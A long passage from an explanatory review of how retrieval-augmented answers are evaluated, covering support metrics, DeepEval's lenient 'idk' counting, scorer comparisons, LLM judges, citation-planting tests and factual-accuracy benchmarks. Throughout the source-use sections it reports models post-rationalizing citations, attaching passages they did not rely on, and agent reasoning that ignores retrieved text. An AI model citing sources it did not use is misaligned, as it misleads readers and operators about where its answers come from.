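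A citation sometimes supports only part of a statement. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested seven automatic scorers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had labelled as full, partial or no support. About 11% were partial. The best scorer separated full support from none fairly well, but struggled to tell partial support from either. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no verdict cannot record partial support. Splitting sentences into claims and checking each one removes much of the problem.

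**Conflicting passages.** If the context contains both the old and the current hours pages, and neither is dated, a hearer would not agree that "according to these pages, the library closes at 6 pm on Fridays". The context does support the claim that one page gives 5 pm and the other gives 6 pm.

The usual scores can miss this. If the answer cites only the old page, citation recall is 1, because the formula uses only the passages that the answer cites. A judge that looks for any supporting line may also accept "6 pm". To catch these cases, evaluators need to tell the judge how to treat conflicting passages and include some in their tests.

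A refusal such as "I couldn't find the library's fees" makes no claim about the library, so the faithfulness formula becomes zero divided by zero. A judge may, however, treat the refusal as a claim. Mohammadi ran Ragas on 20 answers and found that it counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. All 20 answers scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* advises users to exclude such statements, because counting them lowers the scores of honest answers.

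*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, detects refusals first. A refusal scores 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is at least partly answerable. This rewards appropriate refusals, but the average then mixes support with the decision to abstain. Leaving support undefined for refusals and reporting the answer rate alongside the support score is clearer.

### Support versus absence of contradiction

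The most important case is a claim that the context neither supports nor contradicts, like the one about fees. Under AIS it is unsupported, but some tools count it as faithful.

The *Faithfulness* documentation for DeepEval, another widely available evaluation tool, defines the score as the number of "truthful" claims divided by the number of all claims, much like Ragas. But it counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict any facts in the context. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, a version for another programming language, uses a judge that answers "yes", "no" or "idk" ("I don't know"), and its score adds the "idk" claims to the supported ones.

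The two rules can give very different scores:

| Answer and context | Supported | Contradicted | Neither | Share supported | Share not contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6 pm, and late returns are free", with the old page | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The same answer, with no page | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| "5 pm, and late returns are free", with the old page | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is the only entirely true answer, and it has the lowest scores. This is correct for a measure of support, because the page gives the wrong hour. But a measure of support should not give a perfect score to an answer with no evidence behind it, as the second rule does in the middle row.

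In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, the pseudonymous developer eyanpen describes a real case in which a system gave a detailed technical answer about mobile networks, although its context contained only tables of contents. The judge answered "idk" for all 20 claims. DeepEval counts "idk" claims as faithful by default, so the score was 1.00. When an option to stop counting them as faithful was turned on, the score fell to 0.00.

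DeepEval's descriptions are inconsistent on this point. According to its FAQ, a true claim counts as unfaithful if it is absent from the context, which is the stricter rule. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the score as a count of supported claims. A newer mode combines judgments of support, contradiction and the overall degree of grounding, with double weight on support. Anyone who reports a DeepEval score therefore needs to report the settings too.

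An experiment on medical questions shows how misleading the lenient rule can be. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five search methods and a baseline with no retrieved context on 250 questions, using GPT-4o-mini as both the answering model and DeepEval's judge. The five retrieval systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on faithfulness, while the baseline scored 0.978.

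Bal and Puhan call this result an artifact, because a model with no context has nothing to contradict. Its answers were much less relevant to the question, scoring 0.287 against 0.658 to 0.701 with retrieval. Under the stricter rule, any answer that made claims without context would have scored 0 for faithfulness.

The artifact also weakens their conclusion that the prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages, suppressed hallucination. They base this on the uniformly high scores of the retrieval systems, but the score rises when the evidence is missing, so it cannot show that the answers stayed within the evidence. The prompt may well have helped.

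### Eight scorers against human labels

Even with the right definition, an evaluator has to choose a model or formula to apply it. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on the next. They compared eight:

- Word overlap is the share of distinct words that the claim and the evidence have in common.
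- MiniLM and MPNet are two models that measure how similar the claim and the evidence are in meaning, and a fourth scorer blends MiniLM with word overlap.
- BERTScore compares the two texts token by token, and gives credit for similar meanings as well as exact matches.
- Two entailment models estimate whether the evidence entails the claim. One learned from MNLI, a general set of entailment examples, and the other had also learned from FEVER, a set of fact-checking examples.
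- MiniCheck is a model built specifically to check claims against documents.

Ding and colleagues separated three tasks that people often treat as one. The first is provenance, or whether a scorer ranks a passage from the right source first. The second is attribution, or whether the cited evidence supports a sentence that a model wrote. The third is fact-checking short, edited claims.

Provenance is the least like support. A scorer can correctly match the library answer to the hours page even though the page has nothing on fees. In one provenance test, where distractor passages shared many words with the answer, MPNet ranked a passage from the right source first in 93% of cases, compared with 78% for word overlap and 59% for an entailment model. On another dataset, HotpotQA, the entailment model was the best of the four scorers tested, at 98%.

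For the other two tasks, people had labelled whether the evidence supported each claim. The results are AUROC values, which measure the chance that a scorer scores a randomly chosen supported claim higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. VitaminC is the fact-checking dataset, and the other five contain generated answers.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
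|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | **0.618** | 0.750 | 0.609 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 | 0.628 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | **0.909** | **0.838** | 0.569 | 0.793 | 0.596 |
| MNLI model | **0.904** | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | **0.800** | 0.811 |
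| FEVER model | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 | **0.894** |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 | 0.810 |

The MNLI model is the best scorer on the short claims of AttributedQA and close to guessing on the long answers of LFQA. BERTScore does the reverse. The scorers' rankings on the two datasets have a Kendall correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Some datasets are harder for every scorer, which accounts for 61% of the variation across the four main answer datasets, but difficulty alone cannot reverse a ranking.

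The MNLI model's failure on LFQA is more plausibly due to long evidence than to long answers. LFQA's evidence averages 321 words, against 103 in AttributedQA. HAGRID's answers are also long, but its evidence consists of short quotations, and the MNLI model is the best scorer there. However, the model does almost as badly on ExpertQA, where the evidence is only about half as long as LFQA's. Letting the model read twice as much text also did not help on LFQA (its score went from 0.531 to 0.527). Ding and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

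On LFQA, the FEVER model reached 0.720 and MiniCheck reached 0.852, so the results do not show that entailment models in general fail on long answers.

### Choosing a scorer for new data

Ding and colleagues call a scorer portable if it stays within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on every dataset for a task. No scorer passed this test on the four answer datasets other than HAGRID (1,610 labelled examples in total). None passed under a simpler rule that allowed a scorer to trail the best by up to 0.05 on each dataset. With a margin of 0.10, only MiniCheck passed.

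They also estimated the cost of a wrong choice. Regret is the AUROC of the best scorer on a dataset minus the AUROC of the scorer that someone chose. Suppose a developer has labels for three datasets, picks the scorer with the best average on them and uses it on the fourth. Applying that rule to the scores above gives these results:

| New dataset | Scorer chosen from the other three | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Regret |
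|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | MNLI model | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average regret is 0.172. Using the MNLI model every time would have lowered the average by 0.060, even though that model failed on LFQA. Using MiniCheck every time would have lowered it to 0.044, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.014 to 0.072. This comparison slightly favors MiniCheck, because identifying it as the best fixed choice required results from all four datasets.

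MiniCheck also did well on eight further datasets with 7,336 examples. It was the best scorer on four of them, and its average regret was only 0.015. These datasets come from a benchmark published with MiniCheck, so they may favour it. Still, a developer with no labelled data has better grounds for choosing MiniCheck than any of the other seven scorers. It is safer, as Ding and colleagues recommend, to have people label a sample of the system's own answers and compare scorers on that sample.

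### A language model as the judge

Many developers would use a large language model instead of any of the eight automatic scorers. Ding and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 examples from each of the four datasets, having it give each claim a support score between 0 and 1. Its AUROC was 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. Unlike the MNLI model, it never scored near chance, and on ExpertQA it did much better than the best automatic scorer. BERTScore had a higher AUROC on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch.

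The judge cost about 100 times as much, and its scores can vary between runs. It also failed to return a usable score for 72 of the 480 examples, and if those were unusually hard, the results above are too favorable. Giving each missing example a neutral score of 0.5 lowered the four figures to between 0.708 and 0.892. But the judge may have done worse because it received at most 1,500 characters of evidence, which is probably less than the average LFQA example contains.

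Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right. In a separate test on 160 examples, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled claims as supported or not. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47. On ExpertQA, they matched the human label in 58% and 63% of cases.

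All of the audit's human-labelled support data is in English, and only one dataset covers fact-checking, so the advantage of entailment models there could come from the type of text rather than the task. The evidence that the best scorer changes was borderline (p = 0.053) in a statistical test that held dataset difficulty fixed. Ding and colleagues studied how well scorers judge single claims, but did not test whether a different scorer would change which RAG system scores highest.

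Mohammadi's pilot has a small example of that. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and no instruction to stay within the material, Haiku handled 54% of question parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the figures were 30% and 32%, a difference well within the margin of error.

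## Source use: did the model rely on the passage it cites?

Suppose the library assistant's next search finds a leaflet that lists late returns as free. The assistant answers, "Late returns are free," and cites the leaflet. The leaflet supports the sentence, but the assistant gave the same answer earlier, when it had no page on fees. It may have produced the answer from training again and then attached the leaflet because it matched. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. A model that took the answer from the leaflet could have written the same text.

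Some researchers call a citation faithful if the passage supports the sentence, which citation recall and similar metrics measure. Others call it faithful only if the model drew on the passage. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) offers clearer terms. A corroborative source supports a statement, and a contributive source influenced the model that wrote the statement. The paper mainly treats training documents as contributive sources. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to text in the model's context.

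Each property can occur without the other:

| | The passage supports the claim | The passage does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used it** | It reads the fee in the leaflet and cites the leaflet | It misreads Saturday's closing time as Friday's and cites that page |
| **The model did not use it** | It states the fee from training and cites the leaflet | It states the fee from training and cites a page about parking |

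Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited passage is in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

### The planting test

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tried to make citations move. They reasoned that if a citation reflects where the model found a fact, adding a few irrelevant words to another passage should not change it, as long as the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations, on real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset (NQ). The test has four steps:

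1. The model receives a question and five passages, and writes an answer with citations.
2. The evaluator takes a cited statement, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", and adds it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The evaluator checks whether the model repeats the statement and now cites the altered passage for it.

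How often the model cited the altered passage depended heavily on which passage the words were added to. The rate was 12% for a random document, 55% for a passage the first answer had already cited for something else, and 57% for a passage the model had judged relevant but not cited.

The paper's summary describes "up to 57% of the citations" as unfaithful. This figure counts only reruns in which the model repeated its original statement, which it did in 63–70% of cases. When the planted words were in the most tempting kind of passage, 57% of these reruns cited them. The figure does not measure how many of Command R+'s ordinary citations point to unused sources. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one statement, so a new citation to the altered passage does not mean that the original citation disappeared.

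### A control without planted words

The test lacked a comparison. A model might cite the altered passage even if nobody had planted anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and subtracted it:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them

One study compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other teams had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' training rewarded correct final answers. Every model had search turned off, received the same five passages for each question and had to end each sentence with exactly one citation.

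In the main version, Khan and Bhuyan copied four consecutive words from a cited sentence and added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. They also turned off random sampling, so removing the four words restores the original context and the original answer, which makes the control rate zero by design.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The base model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article was still in the context.

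The table gives the share of claims for which the citation followed the planted words.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the base model, that is about one claim in seven on NQ and HAGRID, but only one in 34 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters. A rate from one dataset is therefore a poor description of a model in general.

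These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models and counted differently. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They found that the same four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even with nothing planted, because the model had written them before.

Training with a reward for correct answers did not clearly improve source use. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model on any dataset. R-Search had higher rates on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (3.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). Even that result was not significant under two alternative ways of running or scoring the test. A simple explanation is that an agent that cites the wrong passage still earns full reward if its answer is correct.

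The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also tested the agents outside the setting they were trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of NQ questions, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The models' rates therefore come from partly different sets of questions.

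In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. It did in 79–90% of cases, but the control rate was 100% because they had selected passages that the original answer cited. Without the control, the result would look like widespread post-rationalization.

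In the library example, suppose an answer cites the hours page for the closing time and the leaflet for the fees, and an evaluator copies words from the fee claim onto the hours page. The next answer will probably still cite the hours page for the closing time, so counting that as a moved citation would be a mistake. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the attributable rate for the base model was 11–20%.

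### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation shows that copied words can change which passage a model cites, but the model may still have used the passage it cited originally. In the Joker example, it may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times. If the model writes a sentence first and then looks for a passage with matching words, the planted words would change the citation without changing where the answer came from. The moved citation is therefore evidence about how the model chooses citations, but only indirect evidence about how it produced its first answer.

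The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model might answer from training and then choose a citation by comparing the meaning of its answer with that of each passage. Planted words would not change the citation, even though the model had never relied on the cited passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that a model citing the altered passage could be following instructions, since they told the models to answer only from the passages, and planting puts the claim's words there. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. It doesn't justify the Joker citation, because "Heath Ledger plays the" is an unfinished sentence in a summary of something else. But only the second answer lacked support, since the first cited an article that did support it.

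Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the inserted text does not change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal activations from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation.

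One influential activation was at a name in the question that also appeared in the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. Changing that activation could restore or break the citation, although the question's wording was identical in both runs. The activation at the answer was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the writing of the answer.

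If so, the objection to the planting test is stronger, because we can infer little about one process from a change in the other. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap. They also located the mechanism in only one small model, using one document at a time.

Citations can change for reasons unrelated to where a fact came from. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) saved a GPT-5.4 agent's searches and selected 113 pairs of documents in which both documents appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair twice, once as plain prose and once with headings, lists or tables. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer. When they generated answers again from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed. A planting test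 that uses random sampling and no control would count some of these changes as post-rationalization.

### Deleting or altering the passage

Another way to test source use is to change the cited passage and see what happens to the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues start from the idea that if a passage led to a statement, removing it should substantially affect the response. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn this into two scores. Here p is the probability that the model writes the same statement:

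necessity = log p(with the full context) − log p(without the cited text)

sufficiency = log p(with only the cited text) − log p(with the full context)

Suppose the library assistant writes "6 pm" with probability 0.80 when it has the hours page. If removing the page lowers the probability to 0.08, the necessity score is 2.3, using natural logarithms. If the probability falls only to 0.72, the score is 0.1 and the page made little difference to the answer.

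Chuang and colleagues added the two scores and used the total to select better citations and train a model to write them. This raised a combined measure of citation recall and precision by up to 5.3 points on a benchmark of long documents. Rewarding citations that the model depends on can therefore also improve how well the cited passages support its claims.

Deleting a passage can fail to reveal that the model used it when the same fact appears elsewhere in the context. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long documents that repeat facts, such as when a sentence restates a figure from a chart. For each of four models, they took questions the model had answered correctly and hid either the source listed by the benchmark or every copy of the fact they had found. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed source was hidden but not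 when all the copies were. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model.

So if the answer stays the same after one copy is deleted, we know only that the model did not need that copy. Hiding every copy tests whether the answer depends on the document containing the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, though, neither test can identify which copy the model read. With every known copy hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 53% of its questions correctly. It may have relied on training, on copies the researchers missed or on clues in the rest of the document.

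An assistant that read "6 pm" on the hours page might give the same answer from training when the page is removed, so removing the page may not show whether the assistant had relied on it. Altering the page is more informative. If an evaluator changes "6 pm" to "4 pm", a model that relies on the page should answer 4 pm, and one that relies on training should still answer 6 pm. However, this result describes only the altered run, since a model that relied on the original page might stop relying on it once it conflicts with training.

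*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) applies a related method to legal decisions. In one experiment, the researchers gave six models the facts of a human rights case and asked whether a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. They then kept the facts but replaced the article on private and family life with the one on torture. Depending on the model, 80–100% of responses named the original article in their reasoning, but only 31–59% of verdicts changed after the swap.

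The same verdict can be correct for both articles, because a state may have violated both or neither. Verdicts can also change for reasons other than reliance on the passage. When Sadhu and colleagues only reworded the question for five of the models, 14–23% of verdicts changed.

### Does an agent's written reasoning match its searches?

A search agent also leaves a written record of its reasoning, queries and results. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after each search uses the results, and whether the final reasoning supports the answer.

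Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 94% of Search-R1's queries on NQ followed from its reasoning, but that only 69% of its reasoning steps made proper use of the retrieved text. On HotpotQA, where questions require several linked facts, only 56% of the reasoning steps did. ReSearch did only slightly better, at 71% on NQ and 59% on HotpotQA.

Xu and colleagues then trained Search-R1's base model with VERITAS, a method that rewards faithful reasoning as well as correct answers. In the version that rewarded use of the retrieved text, the average score for using that text rose from 0.61 to 0.70 across seven datasets, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same model scored text use and supplied the training reward, so some of the gain in that score may come from learning to produce outputs it scores highly.

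These checks compare one piece of text with another. An agent could summarize a passage accurately and still answer from what it learned in training, so a high score does not show that the agent used the passage.

### When source use matters to a reader

A reader who opens the leaflet and finds that late returns are free has the evidence they need, whether the model took the answer from the leaflet or from its training.

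Source use matters more to the people who run the system. If the town corrects the hours page to 5 pm, an assistant that relies on the page will correct its answer, but one that relies on training may keep answering "6 pm" while citing the corrected page. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that tracing a wrong answer to its source can reveal a passage that the model misread, which a search for supporting passages might never find. Source use also matters to someone challenging an automated decision, who needs to know whether the rule named in the explanation affected the outcome.

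Post-rationalization can mislead even a reader who only wants the cited page to support the answer. Suppose the context contains both the old and the current hours pages, and the assistant learned "6 pm" in training. It may cite the old page because it matches that answer, and ignore the current one. A reader who checks the citation finds "6 pm" but can't tell that the assistant also had a page with a different time.

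## Factual truth: is the answer correct about the world?

A claim is true if it matches the world, regardless of the context. If the town library closes at 5 pm on Fridays, the claim that it does is true whether or not any page the assistant received gives that time.

Whether an answer is factually true also doesn't depend on what the model had a chance to learn. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data ended in September 2023. When asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo Games, although Paris had hosted the Games that summer. The answer is false, but Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination because they use that word for output that conflicts with the training data or the input. This is a third meaning of "hallucination", besides unsupported content and false content.

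### Every test needs a reference

Evaluators with thousands of claims can't check each one directly, as someone could check the library's closing time by standing outside on a Friday afternoon. Instead, they compare each claim with a reference, such as an answer key, an encyclopedia, live search results or an expert's judgment.

A truth score is therefore a support score that uses a different text instead of the context. The evaluator still checks whether the text entails the claim, but now assumes the text is right. *FActScore* (2023), an early method for scoring long answers, treats factual precision "as a function of a given knowledge source". "6 pm" would count as true and "5 pm" as false if the source were the old hours page.

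*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, lists three assumptions behind that method: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Even Wikipedia, a common choice of reference, does not fully meet the last of these. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, took 700 random facts from the English edition and used a search agent to look for contradictions elsewhere in it. They confirmed by hand that 23 of the facts (3.3%) were contradicted, and the agent may have missed others. For example, a Wikipedia table dates a French nobleman's title of Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, the year he was born, but he received it in 1515.

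Such conflicts also appear in benchmarks. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia content contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported, so an annotator who had opened a different article could have given those claims the opposite label.

Evaluators can safely assume that a reference is right if it is much more accurate than the systems under test and its errors don't favor any of them. An encyclopedia is a safe reference for the capital of France. But developers train models on Wikipedia, so if Wikipedia is also the reference, evaluators will mark a model correct when it repeats a mistake it learned there.

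### Short answers and an answer key

The simplest tests use questions with one short answer. Under exact match, an answer scores 1 if its text matches the answer key, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Under a judged match, a person or a language model compares the meanings, so "17:00" can match "5 pm".

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used a judged match for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the researchers read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with only two of the grades. SimpleQA has three scores:

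accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

attempted accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions attempted

F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + questions attempted)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, kept the same scores for a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. In September 2025 they published results for 13 models answering without search, including these:

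| Model | Answer rate | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3 |

All three models were right a little over half the time when they answered. Claude Opus 4's F1 score was about half that of the others because it declined nearly two thirds of the questions. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) recommend tracking both accuracy and attempted accuracy, because a model can avoid every error by refusing to answer.

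F1 also rewards guessing. Its formula implies that one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 55.6 therefore gains by guessing whenever it has more than about a 28% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −p for a wrong answer. If p is 9, the total is positive only when more than 90% of the attempted answers are correct.

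The grading rules also affect the scores. The original rules counted 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as wrong because the answer key has 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues instead gave each numeric answer an accepted range. Small counts still have to be exact, but the margin is about 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones. On the same 1,073 questions, the new ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4.

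A grade of "correct" covers only the direct answer to the question. Haas and colleagues instruct the grader to ignore anything else in the response unless it contradicts the key. If someone asked only about late fees, "Late returns are free, and the library closes at 6 pm on Fridays" would be graded correct even if the closing time were wrong.

The benchmark is also of little use for evaluating RAG systems. Models score almost perfectly on it when they can use tools such as search, so Haas and colleagues recommend it only for measuring parametric knowledge.

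### Wrong answer keys

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. They had a third person answer 1,000 of them, then examined every answer that differed from the key. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Others had two right answers, or reputable sources disagreed about the answer, as with the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

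Haas and colleagues found more problems. After narrowing the set to 1,218 questions, they removed another 145 (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The two rates are not directly comparable, because in earlier steps they had favored questions that leading models got wrong. A correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so choosing hard questions this way also tends to select flawed ones.

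A 3% error rate in a benchmark's answer key hardly matters when one model scores 55% and another scores 35%, but when systems score above 95%, many of their remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the key. Such mistakes can remain in popular benchmarks for years. Bang and colleagues found incorrect answers in the key to TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark of common misconceptions.

### Long answers: factual precision and recall

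A long answer has no single correct wording, so evaluators split it into claims and check each one. *FActScore* defines the score of one answer as:

factual precision = claims that the reference supports ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers, excluding those it declines. SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, extend the method. SAFE checks each claim with web searches, and VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims.

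None of this penalizes an answer for what it leaves out. As *LongRecall* (2025) notes, most work that splits text into claims has focused on precision. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measure both. Their method retrieves documents for the question, extracts a list of facts from them and checks how many of those facts the answer contains:

factual recall = reference facts that the answer covers ÷ all reference facts

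weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all reference facts

Jafari and colleagues use a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. To calculate the fact's importance, they subtract 1 from each rating, divide by 4 and, in their main setting, add the two results.

Suppose a newcomer asks the library assistant how to use the town library, and the reference contains four facts:

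| Reference fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes at 5 pm on Fridays | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Anyone who lives in the town may join | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Loans last three weeks | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| Late returns are free | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

The total importance is 6. Three possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
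| "The town has a library, and late returns are free." | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| "The library closes at 5 pm on Fridays." | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| "Anyone in the town may join, loans last three weeks, late returns are free, and the library closes at 6 pm on Fridays." | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The top answer has perfect precision but is almost useless. The bottom answer is far more helpful to someone who wants to join and borrow a book, although some visitors who rely on it will find the door locked.

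How much an answer should include depends on the question, so recall depends heavily on the list of facts. SAFE divides the number of supported claims by a target instead of using a list. The target is the median number of claims that a group of models wrote. With a target of two, the top answer would have full recall. Jafari and colleagues object that this makes the standard depend on the behavior of the models being tested.

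They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three sets of prompts and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and for LongForm, a set of varied instructions. But on LongFact, which covers 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, had 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision.

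Precision on biographies is surprisingly low, at 6% to 14%. Most of the models' claims were "not supported", meaning the retrieved evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted them. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that factual errors come more often from a lack of evidence than from contradiction. But a claim missing from a handful of retrieved documents may well be true.

Llama 3.1 8B's precision in this study was between 8% and 36%, depending on the prompts. Fadeeva and colleagues, using live web search and some human review, labelled 89% of the claims by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as true. The two studies used different questions, but a gap this wide probably comes mostly from the different references used to check the claims.

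### Facts that changed

An answer key that is right when it is written can be wrong a year later. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the time-sensitive questions in five older benchmarks and searched for the current answers in July 2025. On four of the benchmarks, the key was out of date for 24% to 37% of these questions. One key, published in 2023, still names China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

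The figure for the fifth benchmark, BoolQ, was 64%. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so almost two thirds of those answers would have had to flip in six years, which is hard to believe. The search process also made mistakes, as its answers matched the evidence it had found in about 90% of 105 manually checked cases.

Outdated answer keys lower the scores of up-to-date models the most. Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 24% of GPT-4o-mini's responses to the time-sensitive questions matched the current answer but not the key. Outdated passages can also lead a model to give outdated answers. When Qwen2.5-7B answered BoolQ questions from memory, it agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the key. With BoolQ's original passages in its context, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

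Some benchmarks avoid facts that change over time. SimpleQA would not include a question about who a television character's partner is, but it would include one about who the partner was in season 13. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) limits its closed-book questions in a similar way. This keeps the answer keys accurate, but such tests cannot detect answers that used to be true, like the one the library assistant gave.

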